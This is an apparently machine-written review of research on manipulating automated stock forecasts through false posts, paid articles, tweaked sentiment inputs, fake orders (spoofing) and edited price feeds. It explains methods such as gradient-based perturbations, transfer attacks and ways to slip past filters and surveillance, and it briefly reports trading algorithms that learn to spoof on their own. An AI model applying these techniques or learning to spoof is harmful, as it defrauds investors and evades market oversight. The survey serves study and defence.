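# Manipulating automated stock forecasts through text and through trades in related assets

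## How automated stock forecasts use outside data

In finance, a forecasting model is a computer program that uses past data to predict a security's future price or whether the price will rise or fall. Investment firms use these programs to decide what to buy and sell, and some connect them to software that places orders automatically. Most of the data is public, including share prices, trading volumes, economic statistics, news, and social-media posts. Anyone can write a post or, with enough money, move a share price slightly by trading, so an outsider may be able to change a model's predictions without breaking into the computer that runs it.

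Researchers have proposed several ways to manipulate automated stock forecasts and tested some of them in simulations. The least familiar is to trade other stocks whose prices the model also uses, without trading the target stock. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) suggests, as an intuition, that this is "arguably harder to detect" than planting bad news on social media. Whether this is true depends on how the models work and who is trying to detect the manipulation.

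### From data to an order

The target is the stock whose forecast an attacker wants to change. The simplest model predicts the target's future prices from its past prices alone, such as those from the last two weeks. Any other data a model uses is external input. The model in *Structure Over Signal* (2025) covers ten technology stocks and uses market data, company valuations, ownership and the sentiment of financial news. It predicts each stock's next return minus the return of the S&P 500 index. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies models that use tweets and prices to predict only whether a stock's price will rise or fall. Liu and colleagues studied models that predict a probability distribution, which shows the possible future values and how likely they are.

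A trading rule has to turn these outputs into orders, and the rule matters to an attacker as much as the forecast does. A simple rule buys on "up" and sells on "down". *DeltaLag* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead ranked hundreds of stocks by predicted return, bought the top tenth and sold short the bottom tenth (selling borrowed shares, which pays off if the price falls). Under a rule like that, pushing a stock slightly down the ranking triggers a short sale if it was just above the bottom tenth, but no trade if it was in the middle.

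Such forecasts are also weak. On S&P 500 stocks, the rank correlation between Zhou and colleagues' predictions and the actual returns was 0.026 (1 is perfect and 0 is useless). The strategy still earned about 10 basis points (0.1 percent) a day in a test on past data, while trading typically costs 2 to 5 basis points. With a margin that thin, even a modest forecasting error could erase a user's profit.

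### Why other stocks help to predict a stock

A related asset is another security whose price the model uses to forecast the target. Model builders choose assets that share an industry, supply chain or shareholders with the target, or whose prices have moved with it. *RankGLU* (2026) lists these as the usual options and warns that the links become outdated as markets change.

Supply chains give the clearest example of useful outside data. In June 2001 the golf company Callaway cut its revenue forecast, and its shares fell 30 percent in two days. Coastcast, which made golf club heads, depended on Callaway for half its sales, yet analysts did not change their forecasts for Coastcast, and its share price took two months to react. *Economic Links and Predictable Returns* (Cohen and Frazzini, 2008) describes this case and reports the same lag across American suppliers between 1980 and 2004. Buying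 the suppliers whose customers' shares had done best the month before, and shorting those whose customers' shares had done worst, earned abnormal returns of 1.55 percent a month. Cohen and Frazzini attribute the lag to investors not paying attention. A model with Callaway's share price among its inputs would have had information about Coastcast that Coastcast's own price history did not contain.

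Prices respond to news at different speeds, and Coastcast is an extreme example. Shares that are cheap to trade, or whose owners follow the news closely, may move first. Prices in one country can also lag behind those in another. *A Bipartite Graph Approach to U.S.-China Cross-Market Return Forecasting* found that American stock returns help to forecast Chinese ones much more than the reverse, and that accuracy falls as the time gap between the two returns widens.

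An automated forecast may use another stock's returns for only a few minutes. In *Sparse Signals in the Cross-Section of Returns*, Chinco, Clark-Joseph and Ye (2017) forecast returns one minute ahead, using a statistical method called the LASSO to choose predictors from more than 2,000 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange. The LASSO is a regression with a penalty on the size of every coefficient. With a single predictor, it sets the coefficient to zero if the ordinary estimate is smaller in size than a threshold λ, and otherwise shrinks the estimate toward zero by λ, so it keeps only strong predictors. It kept 12.7 other stocks on average. For 50 minutes on October 6, 2010, the returns of Family Dollar, a discount retailer, predicted those of a fifth of the oil-and-gas industry. Fewer than 5 percent of the chosen predictors stayed in use for more than 15 minutes in a row, so an attacker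 would have to find such a link quickly to exploit it.

Stocks can also move together because the same people hold them, though later work weakened one piece of evidence for this. *Comovement* (Barberis, Shleifer and Wurgler, 2005) studied companies joining the S&P 500, which should not alter their business. Between 1976 and 2000, a stock's daily sensitivity to the index rose by 0.326 on average after it joined, while its sensitivity to the rest of the market fell by about as much. *Comovement revisited* (Chen, Singal and Whitelaw, 2016) compared the added stocks with similar stocks outside the index and found that almost all of the excess comovement disappeared.

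Evidence from funds is stronger because it does not rely on index additions. A trading scandal in 2003 led investors to pull money out of the mutual funds involved. Antón and Polk (2014), in *Connected Stocks*, used the resulting changes in ownership to argue that shared ownership itself makes stocks move together. Exchange-traded funds, baskets of shares that trade like a single share, have a similar effect. When buyers push the fund's price above the value of its basket, arbitrageurs sell the fund and buy the shares inside it, which puts upward pressure on all their prices. Da and Shive (2017), in *Exchange traded funds and asset return correlations*, linked heavier trading in such funds to closer movement among the stocks they hold, though the effect was modest. The average stock in their sample was held by 26 of these funds.

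Moving together is not yet prediction, of course. Two stocks that always jump at the same instant tell a forecaster nothing in advance. The information comes from a lag, as with Coastcast, or from a temporary push that later wears off. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Stock Predictability via LLM-Augmented Semantic Networks*, built a model on the expectation that gaps between linked stocks will close. It sets the prices of two stocks to 1 at a common starting date and tracks the gap *s* between them. From the gap's past average μ and standard deviation σ it computes

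z = (s − μ) / σ

A large z means the target stock has become expensive relative to its partner, so the model lowers its forecast for the target. Suppose the average gap is zero and σ is 0.02. If the partner falls from 1.00 to 0.96 while the target stays at 1.00, z rises from 0 to 2 and the target gets a sell signal. The full signal adds up these scores over all of the target's partners, with more weight on those that have tracked it most closely, so a single partner usually supplies only part of the signal.

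Huang and colleagues also used a language model to remove partners whose annual reports were similar only in wording, and their results improved. An attacker, however, can use a link that exists only in the model, without any economic basis.

Some models forecast a stock almost entirely from other stocks' data. DeltaLag uses the target's own history to choose two "leader" stocks, then forecasts from the leaders' data alone, and it beat versions that forecast from the target's past. Among 500 stocks, it picked only about 38 different leaders on a typical day, so each leader informed about 26 forecasts on average. Manipulating one leader could therefore affect many forecasts, but leading stocks are often large. In Cohen and Frazzini's data, the average customer was larger than 90 percent of listed firms, while the average supplier was mid-sized. An attacker trying to mislead a forecast of the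 supplier through its customer would have to move the larger firm's stock.

### Small changes, wrong answers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong output. In the standard illustration, from image recognition, a photograph of a panda with a faint layer of added noise still looks like a panda to people, but the software labels it a gibbon. The simplest method calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel pushes the model towards the wrong label, then shifts each pixel by a small fixed amount in that direction. An attacker can apply the same method to prices instead of pixels.

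The change an attacker makes to the input is called the perturbation. If x is the original input, f the model and δ the perturbation, the attacker wants f(x + δ) to be wrong while the size of δ, written ‖δ‖, stays below some limit ε. Size can be measured as the largest change to any single value or as the number of values changed; for text, Xie and colleagues counted altered tweets and words. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of trustworthy AI in finance, describes a model's robustness as the smallest distance from an input to the point where the model's answer changes. None of these measures accounts for how many dollars the change would take. A 1 percent shift counts the same for Apple as for a company that hardly trades, but most people could afford to cause only the second.

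Working out the right perturbation is easiest with white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's internal workings. Investment firms keep how their models work secret, so a real attacker would face a black box. The usual workaround is transfer, which means building the attack on one model and hoping it works on another. *The Black Tuesday Attack* (Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues, 2025) argues that such attacks are possible but reports no experiment. It proposes training a stand-in model on public market data, on the grounds that models trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns, whatever their internal design. This is plausible, and transfer is well established for images, but it should work less well against a firm that buys private data or retrains its model often.

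Security researchers call an attack on a model already in use evasion. They distinguish it from poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the data the model learns from. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, divides evasion into white-box and black-box attacks in its taxonomy and treats transfer alongside them. The distinction between evasion and poisoning is slightly less clear in markets, because today's prices and posts end up in next year's training data. But the attacks of Xie, Liu and Hofweber and their colleagues are all evasion.

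### Three ways in

An attacker can tamper directly with the target stock's own price or order data, which every model of the stock is likely to use. This also leaves traces in the same stock from which the attacker hopes to profit.

A text-based attack adds or alters text that the model reads. It costs little and requires no capital or access to an exchange. An outsider can normally add new posts but can't edit other people's without taking over an account, as hackers did with the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013.

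The remaining route is to trade in related assets. Researchers call it an indirect attack when someone changes the forecast of one series by altering only other series. The attacker needs money to do this and may lose it, because they are trading to move the price and not because the trade is a good one. But the resulting input is genuine, since the related asset did trade at that price.

### From a changed input to a gain

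By whichever route, five things have to happen in turn, and each can fail.

1. **The input changes.** A platform may delete the post, or the model's own filter may discard it as irrelevant. Other traders may push a related asset's price back before the model reads it.
2. **The forecast changes.** In Xie and colleagues' main tests, one altered tweet flipped the up-or-down prediction in 12 to 20 percent of attempts, counting only cases that the model had got right beforehand. Most attempts did nothing.
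3. **The model's users trade on it.** The new forecast may not cross the line at which the rule acts. A person may overrule it, or the users may be running different models that disagree.
4. **The price moves.** The orders have to be large enough, and go in the same direction, to outweigh everyone else's. Pressure with no news behind it also tends to fade: Da and Shive found signs of overshooting and reversal in stocks with heavy fund trading.
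5. **The attacker gains, or does the intended damage.** A profit has to exceed what it cost to change the input. Hofweber and colleagues say this is hard to predict even for a single stock, and they expect an attack on a whole index to lose money, which would suit only someone who wanted to cause harm.

The probabilities of the steps multiply, so if each step had an even chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would succeed about 3 times in 100. Hofweber and colleagues answer that an attacker can keep trying. That is true, but each new attempt uses resources and leaves more evidence.

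An attacker who only wants to hurt a forecast's user doesn't need to move the stock's price, because a user who trades on a false forecast can lose money even if the trades are too small to affect the price. Xie and colleagues simulated losses of this kind, which don't show whether anyone could have made money from the attack.

### What "detect" means

Claims that an attack is hard to detect can refer to at least three kinds of detection. The first is a data filter that flags the input before or while the model reads it. Liu and colleagues capped the size of each change "to avoid outlier detection" of this kind. How much a filter helps varies widely. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) tested attacks against forecasting models with automatic detectors in place. With a neural network as the detector, the attacks raised the average error almost sixfold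 on San Francisco traffic data but by less than 1 percent on US birth data. None of these tests used market data.

A human reader may also notice manipulated text, so Xie and colleagues designed their tweets to get past people as well as filters. *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility of news that people would read correctly but trading systems would misread. Even a careful editor would see nothing wrong with such a story.

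In the last sense, used in market surveillance (the monitoring of orders and trades by exchanges and regulators), detection means identifying the culprit. An attack can evade one kind of detection but not another. A filter for false data won't flag a real price, but the trades behind that price leave a record, which a post from a throwaway account may not. Hofweber and colleagues think a group could spread its trades widely enough to make the pattern hard to see, but they allow that a burst of orders aimed at one particular price might give it away.

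## 2013 to 2021: false posts and the first attacks on sentiment signals

At 1:07 p.m. New York time on April 23, 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. The account had nearly two million followers. The Associated Press (2013) announced the hack at 1:12 p.m. Twitter suspended the account 15 minutes after the post, by which time users had retweeted it about 4,000 times, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013).

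By then the market had already fallen. The Dow Jones Industrial Average lost 143.5 points, or 0.98 percent, in what Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message* calls a three-minute plunge. Newsday (2013) reported that the S&P 500 fell and recovered in "about five seconds", which doesn't fit the other accounts and is probably a mistake. Oil prices and US government bond yields also fell as traders moved money into safer assets. These moves reversed quickly, and the S&P 500 ended the day up 1.04 percent.

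The usual figure for the damage is $136.5 billion. According to International Business Times, Reuters calculated it by applying the S&P 500's 0.93 percent drop to the index's total value of about $14.6 trillion. This was a paper loss at the lowest point of the drop, and investors who held on recovered it within minutes. Only those who sold near the bottom actually lost money, and the people who bought from them gained.

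### Did machines cause the 2013 fall?

Daily Maverick reported that some traders blamed automatic trading for the fall and the rebound. A commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, said that the agency was looking into the episode but could not yet say what had happened. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, asked whether "high-frequency reading", in which programs scan text and immediately trade on it, had crashed the market. Gandel also noted that less than a year earlier the futurist Jamais Cascio had predicted a similar crash, in which hackers would plant a fake story on a major news site and Twitter bots would spread it.

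The speed of the fall is the main evidence that automated trading caused it, and it is weak evidence because three minutes is plenty of time for a person to read one sentence and sell. The report also came from one of the world's best-known news agencies, so a careful human trader had good reason to believe it.

"Automatic trading" also covers programs that never read a word. Some sell because prices are falling, and others stop offering to buy when prices jump around. Either kind could have deepened a fall that people started. The episode was a text-based attack on a model only if a program read the tweet and traded on it, and finding that out would take order records that show who sold first. Index charts and traders' impressions can't settle it. (Researchers have since been able to test machine readers directly, by giving false news to trading agents built on language models.)

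Xie and colleagues do not count the tweet as an adversarial attack because it would have misled a person as easily as a model.

### The tariff headline of April 2025

A later false report moved the market much further and began with a much smaller account. On April 7, 2025, as stocks fell over President Trump's new tariffs, posts on X claimed that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. Hassett had given a television interview that morning. The S&P 500 had opened down 4.7 percent and swung to a gain of 3.4 percent. It added $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18 a.m., then lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41 after the White House denied the story, according to Dow Jones data in Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*.

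The earliest post that Euronews (2025) found came from an account with about 800 followers. Michigan Public (2025) reported cheering on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange at about 10:12, roughly a minute before "Walter Bloomberg" posted, an account with more than 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News. People often blame that account for the rally, which it may have prolonged but can't have started.

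News organizations then made the claim look better supported than it was. CNBC put it in an on-screen banner while "chasing the news of the market moves in real-time", as its spokesperson told NBC News. Reuters published a story based on CNBC's banner. When a reporter asked the 800-follower account for its source, it cited CNBC and Reuters, according to The Insider. The price rise had helped get the claim on air, and the broadcast then served as evidence for it. A forecasting model that counted the posts, the banner and the wire story as three separate confirmations would have greatly overestimated the evidence for the claim. To detect that all three came from the same rumor, it would have needed provenance, a verifiable record of where each item came from.

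There may have been no attacker. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) traced the headline to one person's misreading of Hassett's remarks. The reaction was also large largely because investors were desperate for news of a tariff pause. Someone who planted a false story on an ordinary morning could not count on a similar reaction.

### Paid articles about small companies

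In single episodes like these, nobody knows what prices would have done that morning without the false report, and false reports that don't move prices don't make the news. Economists have been better able to measure the effects of fraudulent articles about individual companies, because there are many of them and they can be compared with honest ones on the same websites.

The best evidence began with Rick Pearson, a regular contributor to the investment website Seeking Alpha. A public relations firm offered Pearson money to promote certain stocks with false information and to keep quiet about the payment. Pearson instead went undercover, collected more than a hundred such articles by other writers and gave them to the SEC, which filed the first resulting lawsuit in October 2014. *Fake News* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2019) combined Pearson's collection with articles the SEC had identified.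 The resulting dataset contained 171 fake articles by 20 authors about 47 listed companies, plus 334 articles by the same authors that showed no sign of payment or falsehood.

They first measured trading volume, dividing each day's volume by the stock's average over roughly the previous six months, excluding the latest month. Over the three days after publication, this ratio rose about 50 percent more for fake articles than for others. Price swings specific to the company were about 40 percent larger. Among the smallest companies (those below the tenth percentile of the New York Stock Exchange by size), the average fake article was followed by a price rise of 8 percent over six months. The rise disappeared over a year, and the stocks eventually fell to 2.5 percent below their starting price.

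The 8 percent is probably too high as an estimate of the articles' own effect, because the SEC tends to prosecute schemes that worked, and because the companies tended to issue press releases and regulatory filings around the same time as part of the same campaign. These effects are hard to separate in the first case, Galena Biopharma. Its shares rose from about $2 to over $7 between the summer of 2013 and January 2014, while at least twelve paid articles appeared and insiders sold stock. The price jumped on the day some of the articles appeared, but the company's other promotion could also have contributed.

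Promoters had paid only for articles about small companies. To study larger ones, Kogan and colleagues looked for probable fakes among about 350,000 articles on Seeking Alpha and a rival site, the Motley Fool. They used software that scores how honest a text sounds. Liars tend to say "I" less often and write shorter sentences, for example. From the known cases they worked out how common each score was among fake and genuine articles, then applied Bayes' rule:

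P(F | S) = P(S | F) P(F) / [P(S | F) P(F) + P(S | T) P(T)]

Here S is the score, F means fake, and T means genuine. They called an article fake if this probability was above 20 percent. They estimated that about 2.8 percent of Seeking Alpha articles were fake, so a score had to be nearly nine times as common among fake articles as among genuine ones for the probability to exceed 20 percent.

In this larger sample the price effects were much weaker for the smallest companies and absent for large ones. The software may account for some of this weakness, because it missed 154 of the 171 fakes among the known cases. It flagged 18 articles, 17 of them correctly. A data filter with the same error rates would rarely block honest news but would let nine out of ten paid articles through to the model.

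Clarke, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, were more optimistic about the market and the filters. They studied Seeking Alpha articles from a related SEC crackdown in 2017. Fake articles drew more attention than legitimate ones, as Kogan and colleagues had also found, but trading volume rose less and prices reacted less. Clarke and colleagues concluded that the market "appears to price fake news correctly". Readers who left comments could not spot the fakes, and the site's editors did only a little better. Machine-learning programs, however, could identify the fakes from their language.

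The two studies reach different conclusions about whether investors discount fake articles, perhaps partly because their samples and comparison groups differ. Neither provides much evidence that a paid article can move a large company's shares. Kogan and colleagues do provide fairly good evidence of a temporary effect for small companies with many individual shareholders.

Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2023) found in *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* that trading in response to all news on these sites fell after the SEC's investigation of the fraud became public. For small companies, volume dropped by 23.5 percent, even though most of the articles were honest. A forecasting model trained on earlier data would have relied on a link between articles and trading that had since weakened, so its forecasts would have become worse even if nobody attacked it.

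### Attacking the sentiment signal

In all these cases the false text was meant to persuade people. In 2020 Deza, Rowat and Papernot considered an attacker who wants to mislead a forecasting model instead. The attack in their paper, *On the Robustness of Sentiment Analysis for Stock Price Forecasting*, is probably the first deliberate one on a forecast of this kind. The attacker uses tweets to change the sentiment that the model detects about a company. This is an evasion attack, so it leaves the training data unchanged. The paper measures the harm with a simulated portfolio.

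In a follow-up, *Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems*, Deza, Travers and colleagues (2021) present much the same idea as a stress test that a firm can run on its own model. They built a complete trading system for eight randomly chosen companies in the S&P 500, using tweets from 2016 to 2020. FinBERT, a language model trained to judge the tone of financial text, gave each tweet a probability of being positive, neutral or negative. The system condensed the tweets from the 24 hours before the market opened into 13 numbers, including the average positive score, the share of negative tweets, the total number of tweets and the average number of likes. A neural network called DeepAR took these numbers and the stock's past returns as input and forecast the day's return as a probability distribution, with a mean, a spread and a third value for how likely extreme outcomes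 are.

The system bought at the opening price and sold at the close if the predicted return was above a threshold. One version set the threshold at zero, so it traded on any positive forecast. A stricter version required a predicted return at least one standard deviation above the recent average.

To manipulate a forecast, Deza and colleagues calculated how sensitive it was to each of the 13 numbers on each past day that the model used. On each of those days they changed the most influential number slightly:

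x′ = x + d · sign(∂θ/∂x) · ε

Here x is the original number and θ is the part of the forecast they want to change, such as its mean. The direction d is +1 to raise θ and −1 to lower it, and ε is the size of the step. This is the panda method from image recognition, applied to one input at a time. They skipped any change that would take a number outside its historical range, because a basic data filter might catch it.

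This is a white-box attack that changes the 13 summary numbers directly. In practice, an outsider can only add tweets, and the effect of each one depends on how many others there are. Over the five years, Hasbro had about 1.2 million tweets, or some 660 a day, while Diamondback Energy had 16,500, or about nine a day. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the average positive score from 0.30 to 0.33. One glowing tweet would lift Diamondback's average to 0.37, but Hasbro would need about 30 to reach 0.33. The extra tweets would also change other numbers, such as the total count, which might push the forecast the wrong way. Deza and colleagues did not test whether anyone could write tweets that produced the exact combination they had calculated.

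The manipulation made the forecasts worse. For the software company Autodesk, raising the forecast's mean increased the typical error by 20 percent, while raising its spread increased the error by only 1 percent. The effect on profits was less consistent. Deza and colleagues manipulated each stock's forecasts in six ways, raising or lowering one of the three parts of the distribution each time. The table shows the percentage returns from the rule of trading on any positive forecast, over a test period of fewer than 120 trading days.

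| Company | Original return | Lowest after manipulation | Highest after manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamondback Energy | 43.2 | −10.3 | 41.2 |
| Celanese | 42.8 | 20.6 | 39.7 |
| Hasbro | 19.2 | −3.0 | 15.1 |
| Charter Communications | 12.2 | 6.1 | 15.1 |
| Xilinx | 11.5 | −3.2 | 7.5 |
| BorgWarner | 4.3 | −9.6 | 8.7 |
| Autodesk | −11.3 | −16.8 | −6.9 |
| Cardinal Health | −11.7 | −15.6 | −11.0 |

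Returns fell in 39 of the 48 cases and rose in the other nine. With the stricter rule, they fell in 29, stayed the same in six and rose in 13. A worse forecast can easily leave profits unchanged. If the model predicts a gain of 4 percent and the attacker lowers that to 2 percent, a rule with a threshold of zero still triggers a purchase. If the attacker prevents a trade that would have lost money, the victim is better off.

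Charter Communications, the cable company, shows why the measure of harm matters. Raising the forecast's mean made the system trade on 74.7 percent of days instead of 40 percent, and the average return per trade fell from 0.32 to 0.17 percent. Multiplying the share of days traded by the return per trade gives about 0.13 percent per day in both cases, so the system earned almost the same before trading costs. The harm would have come from the extra costs of trading nearly twice as often.

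The original system also performed poorly. It lost money on Autodesk, while holding the shares would have earned 18 percent, and it beat the obvious baseline for predicting direction in only 7 of 16 cases across daily and hourly tests. Deza and colleagues did not compare their changes with random ones of the same size, so some of the lost profit may reflect a lucky run that any change would have disrupted. The simulation has no attacker who trades, and the system's orders don't move the price, so it can't show whether the attack would make money.

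### What seemed necessary by 2021

The evidence at this point suggested that false text could move prices, but that a large effect needed either a trusted account, as with the Associated Press tweet, or many posts. Shifting an average sentiment score by adding tweets seemed to require many posts, at least for companies that people talk about often.

One exception had already occurred in 2018, when a pseudonymous author on Seeking Alpha accused Farmland Partners, a company that owns farmland, of inventing earnings and risking insolvency. Moss recounts in *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News* that the company called the claims false, but its shares fell about 40 percent after this one article, which had no famous name behind it. Moss's research also found that companies with less transparent accounts are more vulnerable to such articles, according to the University of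 Colorado Boulder (2025), probably because investors have less to check the claims against. The Farmland Partners article was long, detailed and alarming, and it persuaded human readers. In 2022 Xie and colleagues tested whether a model could be misled by much less, by changing a single word in a tweet.

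## 2020 to 2025: tampering with the target's own price data

Direct tampering means changing the target stock's own price or order data. It is the natural standard for judging attacks through text or trades in related assets. An attacker can place orders in the stock, which changes the data everybody receives, or break into a model's price feed and edit the numbers. Since 2020 researchers have tested both methods, but only on recorded data and in artificial markets.

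Each case leaves different evidence. The exchange records every order and the firm that sent it. An edited price never occurred in the market, so anyone with a second copy of the data can see that it is wrong.

### Fake orders

An order to buy a share at $9.00 or less waits in the exchange's order book until someone sells at that price or the buyer cancels. Short-term forecasting models often read the book, because a surplus of buyers suggests that the price is about to rise. A common measure is the imbalance

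I = (V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a)

where V_b is the number of shares wanted at the highest buying price and V_a is the number on offer at the lowest selling price. If buyers want 300 shares and sellers offer 100, I is 0.5.

Traders were faking demand in the order book long before anyone used machine learning to do it. In spoofing, a trader who wants to sell places large buy orders, waits for others to react to the apparent demand, sells at the higher price and cancels the buy orders. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned the practice on markets overseen by the CFTC, the US futures regulator. In stock markets, the authorities rely on broader laws against manipulation and fraud. In both cases, the authorities have to prove that the trader meant to cancel, according to *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*, a guide by the law firm King & Spalding. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) describe spoofing as very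 difficult to detect among the vast number of changes to the order book, but note that regulators have successfully prosecuted many traders for market abuse.

Spoofers seldom place fake orders at the best price, where somebody might accept them. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) points out that they place them a little further away, so the simple imbalance above misses them. Fabre and Challet trained a neural network on bitcoin and ether orders from the exchange Coinbase to predict how each new order would shift the price over the next second, then calculated whether a spoofer could expect to gain from that shift. By this test, 31 percent of large orders could have spoofed the market, though most of them may have been honest.

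Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, had a program work out which orders would fool a forecasting model. They used Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from the first hour of trading on days in September and October 2019. Each snapshot of the book, taken every hundredth of a second, showed the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices. They reduced it to a single number, the size-weighted average price:

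SWA = Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ sᵢ

Here pᵢ is one of the 20 prices and sᵢ is the number of shares waiting at that price. The models took 60 seconds of these averages (6,000 numbers) as input and predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay roughly the same over the next ten seconds.

A fake order changes this average without any trade. Suppose the book holds only 1,000 shares wanted at $9.00 and 1,000 on offer at $9.02, which gives an average of $9.01. If an attacker offers to buy another 100 shares at $8.95, the average drops to about $9.007, even though most people would take an extra buyer as mildly good news. The simulation adds the 100 shares to every later snapshot that includes that price, until a recorded trade happens there. It then treats the order as filled and removes it. Because each step is a calculation, the program can work out how any order affects the forecast and adjust the orders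 to increase the model's error.

The attacker could only add whole shares at prices already in the order book, and the orders could be worth no more than $100,000 in total. On Ford stock, an ordinary neural network's accuracy fell from 36.6 to 7.2 percent. The orders that caused wrong forecasts were worth about $24,000 on average and made up 0.4 percent of the shares in the book. Random orders worth over $2 million lowered the same model's accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points. The attacker lost less than a dollar on average, before fees, since few of the orders traded.

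Results for General Electric were similar, but accuracy on Nvidia fell by at most 8 points. Nvidia's shares cost about $180 then and Ford's about $9, so $100,000 covers around 550 Nvidia shares or 11,000 Ford shares. With so few Nvidia shares, the attacker can adjust the average only in coarse steps.

Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that this attacker has impossible advantages. It knows the correct answer, sees the whole minute of market data before choosing its first order, and has white-box access to the model. They therefore tried a more realistic version, in which the program uses past data to compute one fixed sequence of orders, including when to place each order and how far from the best price. The attacker can use this sequence at any time without knowing what the market will do. The table shows how often it worked on new Ford data. An attempt succeeded if the model had originally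 been right and switched to the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

| Model under attack | Orders designed on a linear model | Orders designed on a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Neural network | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| LSTM (a network built for sequences) | 31.2% | 40.5% |

The orders made up only about 1 percent of the book, and those designed on one model often worked on another. But all three models used the same size-weighted average and learned from the same data. A model that compared total shares wanted with total shares offered, across all 20 prices, could treat the extra buy order in the example above as a sign of rising demand, the opposite of what the attacker intended.

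The models were also barely more accurate than guessing, which would be right 33 percent of the time, so many of their correct answers were probably marginal enough for a small change in the input to reverse. The other traders in a recording can't respond to the new orders. In a real market some would, and the later snapshots would differ from those the attacker had planned for.

The program placed many of its orders at the edges of the book, much as spoofers do, although it was not instructed to imitate them. Spoofing under US law requires an intent to cancel, however, and the simulated attacker never cancels an order. A real attacker would presumably cancel any unfilled orders at the end of the minute.

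*Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) built a small artificial market in which other traders do respond. It had 40 investors and a market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell. The market maker raised or lowered its prices depending on whether the buy or sell side of the order book was larger. The attacker couldn't see this rule, so it trained a stand-in model to predict the next price move from the order book, then placed small orders designed to fool the stand-in.

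The market maker's median profit fell to 92 percent of its usual level. Random orders of the same size lowered it to 95 percent, so most of the damage came from simply having extra orders in the book. The attacker lost about 50,000 on average in the simulation's currency, almost as much as the market maker's usual median profit of 54,000. The ordinary investors benefited, as their average loss fell from 4,000 to 2,000.

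Miot was not trying to make the attacker a profit, but conventional spoofing, a simpler strategy, can be profitable. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) simulated a market of about a thousand traders in which spoofing made money. It harmed the ten traders that predicted prices from the order book, and larger fake orders harmed them more, up to a limit.

Trading programs may also discover manipulation by themselves. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas, 2024) found that a market-making algorithm learns to spoof more often as its tolerance for holding unsold stock increases. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tested a learning program on a simulated stock whose price responded to the program's trades. The program found a profitable way to move the price and finish with no shares, but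 only when the price was not too volatile.

### Editing the data feed

In the remaining experiments, the attacker changes the numbers a model receives without having to trade. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* (Mode and Hoque, 2020) is an early example. It tested attacks on models that used 60 days of Google stock data to predict the next day's opening price. Changing all the inputs in one step, as in the panda example, raised the typical error by 13 to 16 percent, while changing them in many smaller steps raised it by 27 to 35 percent. Changes designed for one model also raised the error of the others.

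These changes could be as large as 0.2, on a scale where the original price forecasts in the paper's examples were 0.66 and 0.78. Anyone looking at a price chart would probably notice a change of that size.

Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, needed far smaller changes. Their attacker is a dishonest broker, a hacker inside an honest broker's systems, or someone who intercepts the data on its way to the trader. The attacker can change the prices the trading program receives but doesn't know what the market will do next. By the time the attacker had calculated the ideal change for the current prices, those prices would be out of date.

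They solved this by computing in advance a single perturbation that would make the model predict "up" on almost any data. From three trading days in January 2018 they took 120 samples of a stock's prices, half followed by a rise and half by a fall. The program started with a perturbation of zero and went through the samples in batches. Whenever too few samples in a batch produced "up", it found the smallest addition that would fix this, added it to the perturbation, and shrank the total if it exceeded the size limit. It stopped once enough of the whole set produced "up".

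The attacked models were three neural networks: one with ordinary layers, a convolutional one that detects local patterns, and a recurrent one that processes data in order. Each used 25 minutes of prices to predict whether an S&P 500 stock would rise or fall over the next five minutes. They were right 66 to 68 percent of the time on new data, much more often than Goldblum and colleagues' models.

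With white-box access, the perturbation made the models predict "up" in more than 92 percent of cases on average. Half of the test samples were followed by a rise, so the models would have predicted "up" about half the time anyway. The share of predictions that changed, around 40 percent, is a better measure of the damage. Random changes of the same size altered about 16 percent of predictions, in no consistent direction.

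The perturbation was between 0.02 and 0.03 percent of the share price, or 3.6 cents on shares that cost $141 on average. A change this small can matter because the models use movements in the average price from one five-minute block to the next, not the price level. Adding 3.6 cents to every price would change almost nothing, but adding it to one block and not the one before creates a movement of 0.026 percent, which is large enough to look like a trend when the real price is quiet.

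The effect tended to fade over the six weeks of testing. It was weakest in the week of February 2, 2018, when the market fell sharply and the perturbation had to make a falling stock look as if it would rise.

In the black-box tests on IBM and Apple, perturbations designed for one network made the others predict "up" in 93 to 95 percent of cases. These rates are very high for transfer, but the networks had learned from the same data and used the same code to turn prices into inputs. Nehemya and colleagues think this shared code explains the result. Such sharing would be realistic if many amateur traders downloaded the same free program. An investment firm that writes its own code should be harder to attack.

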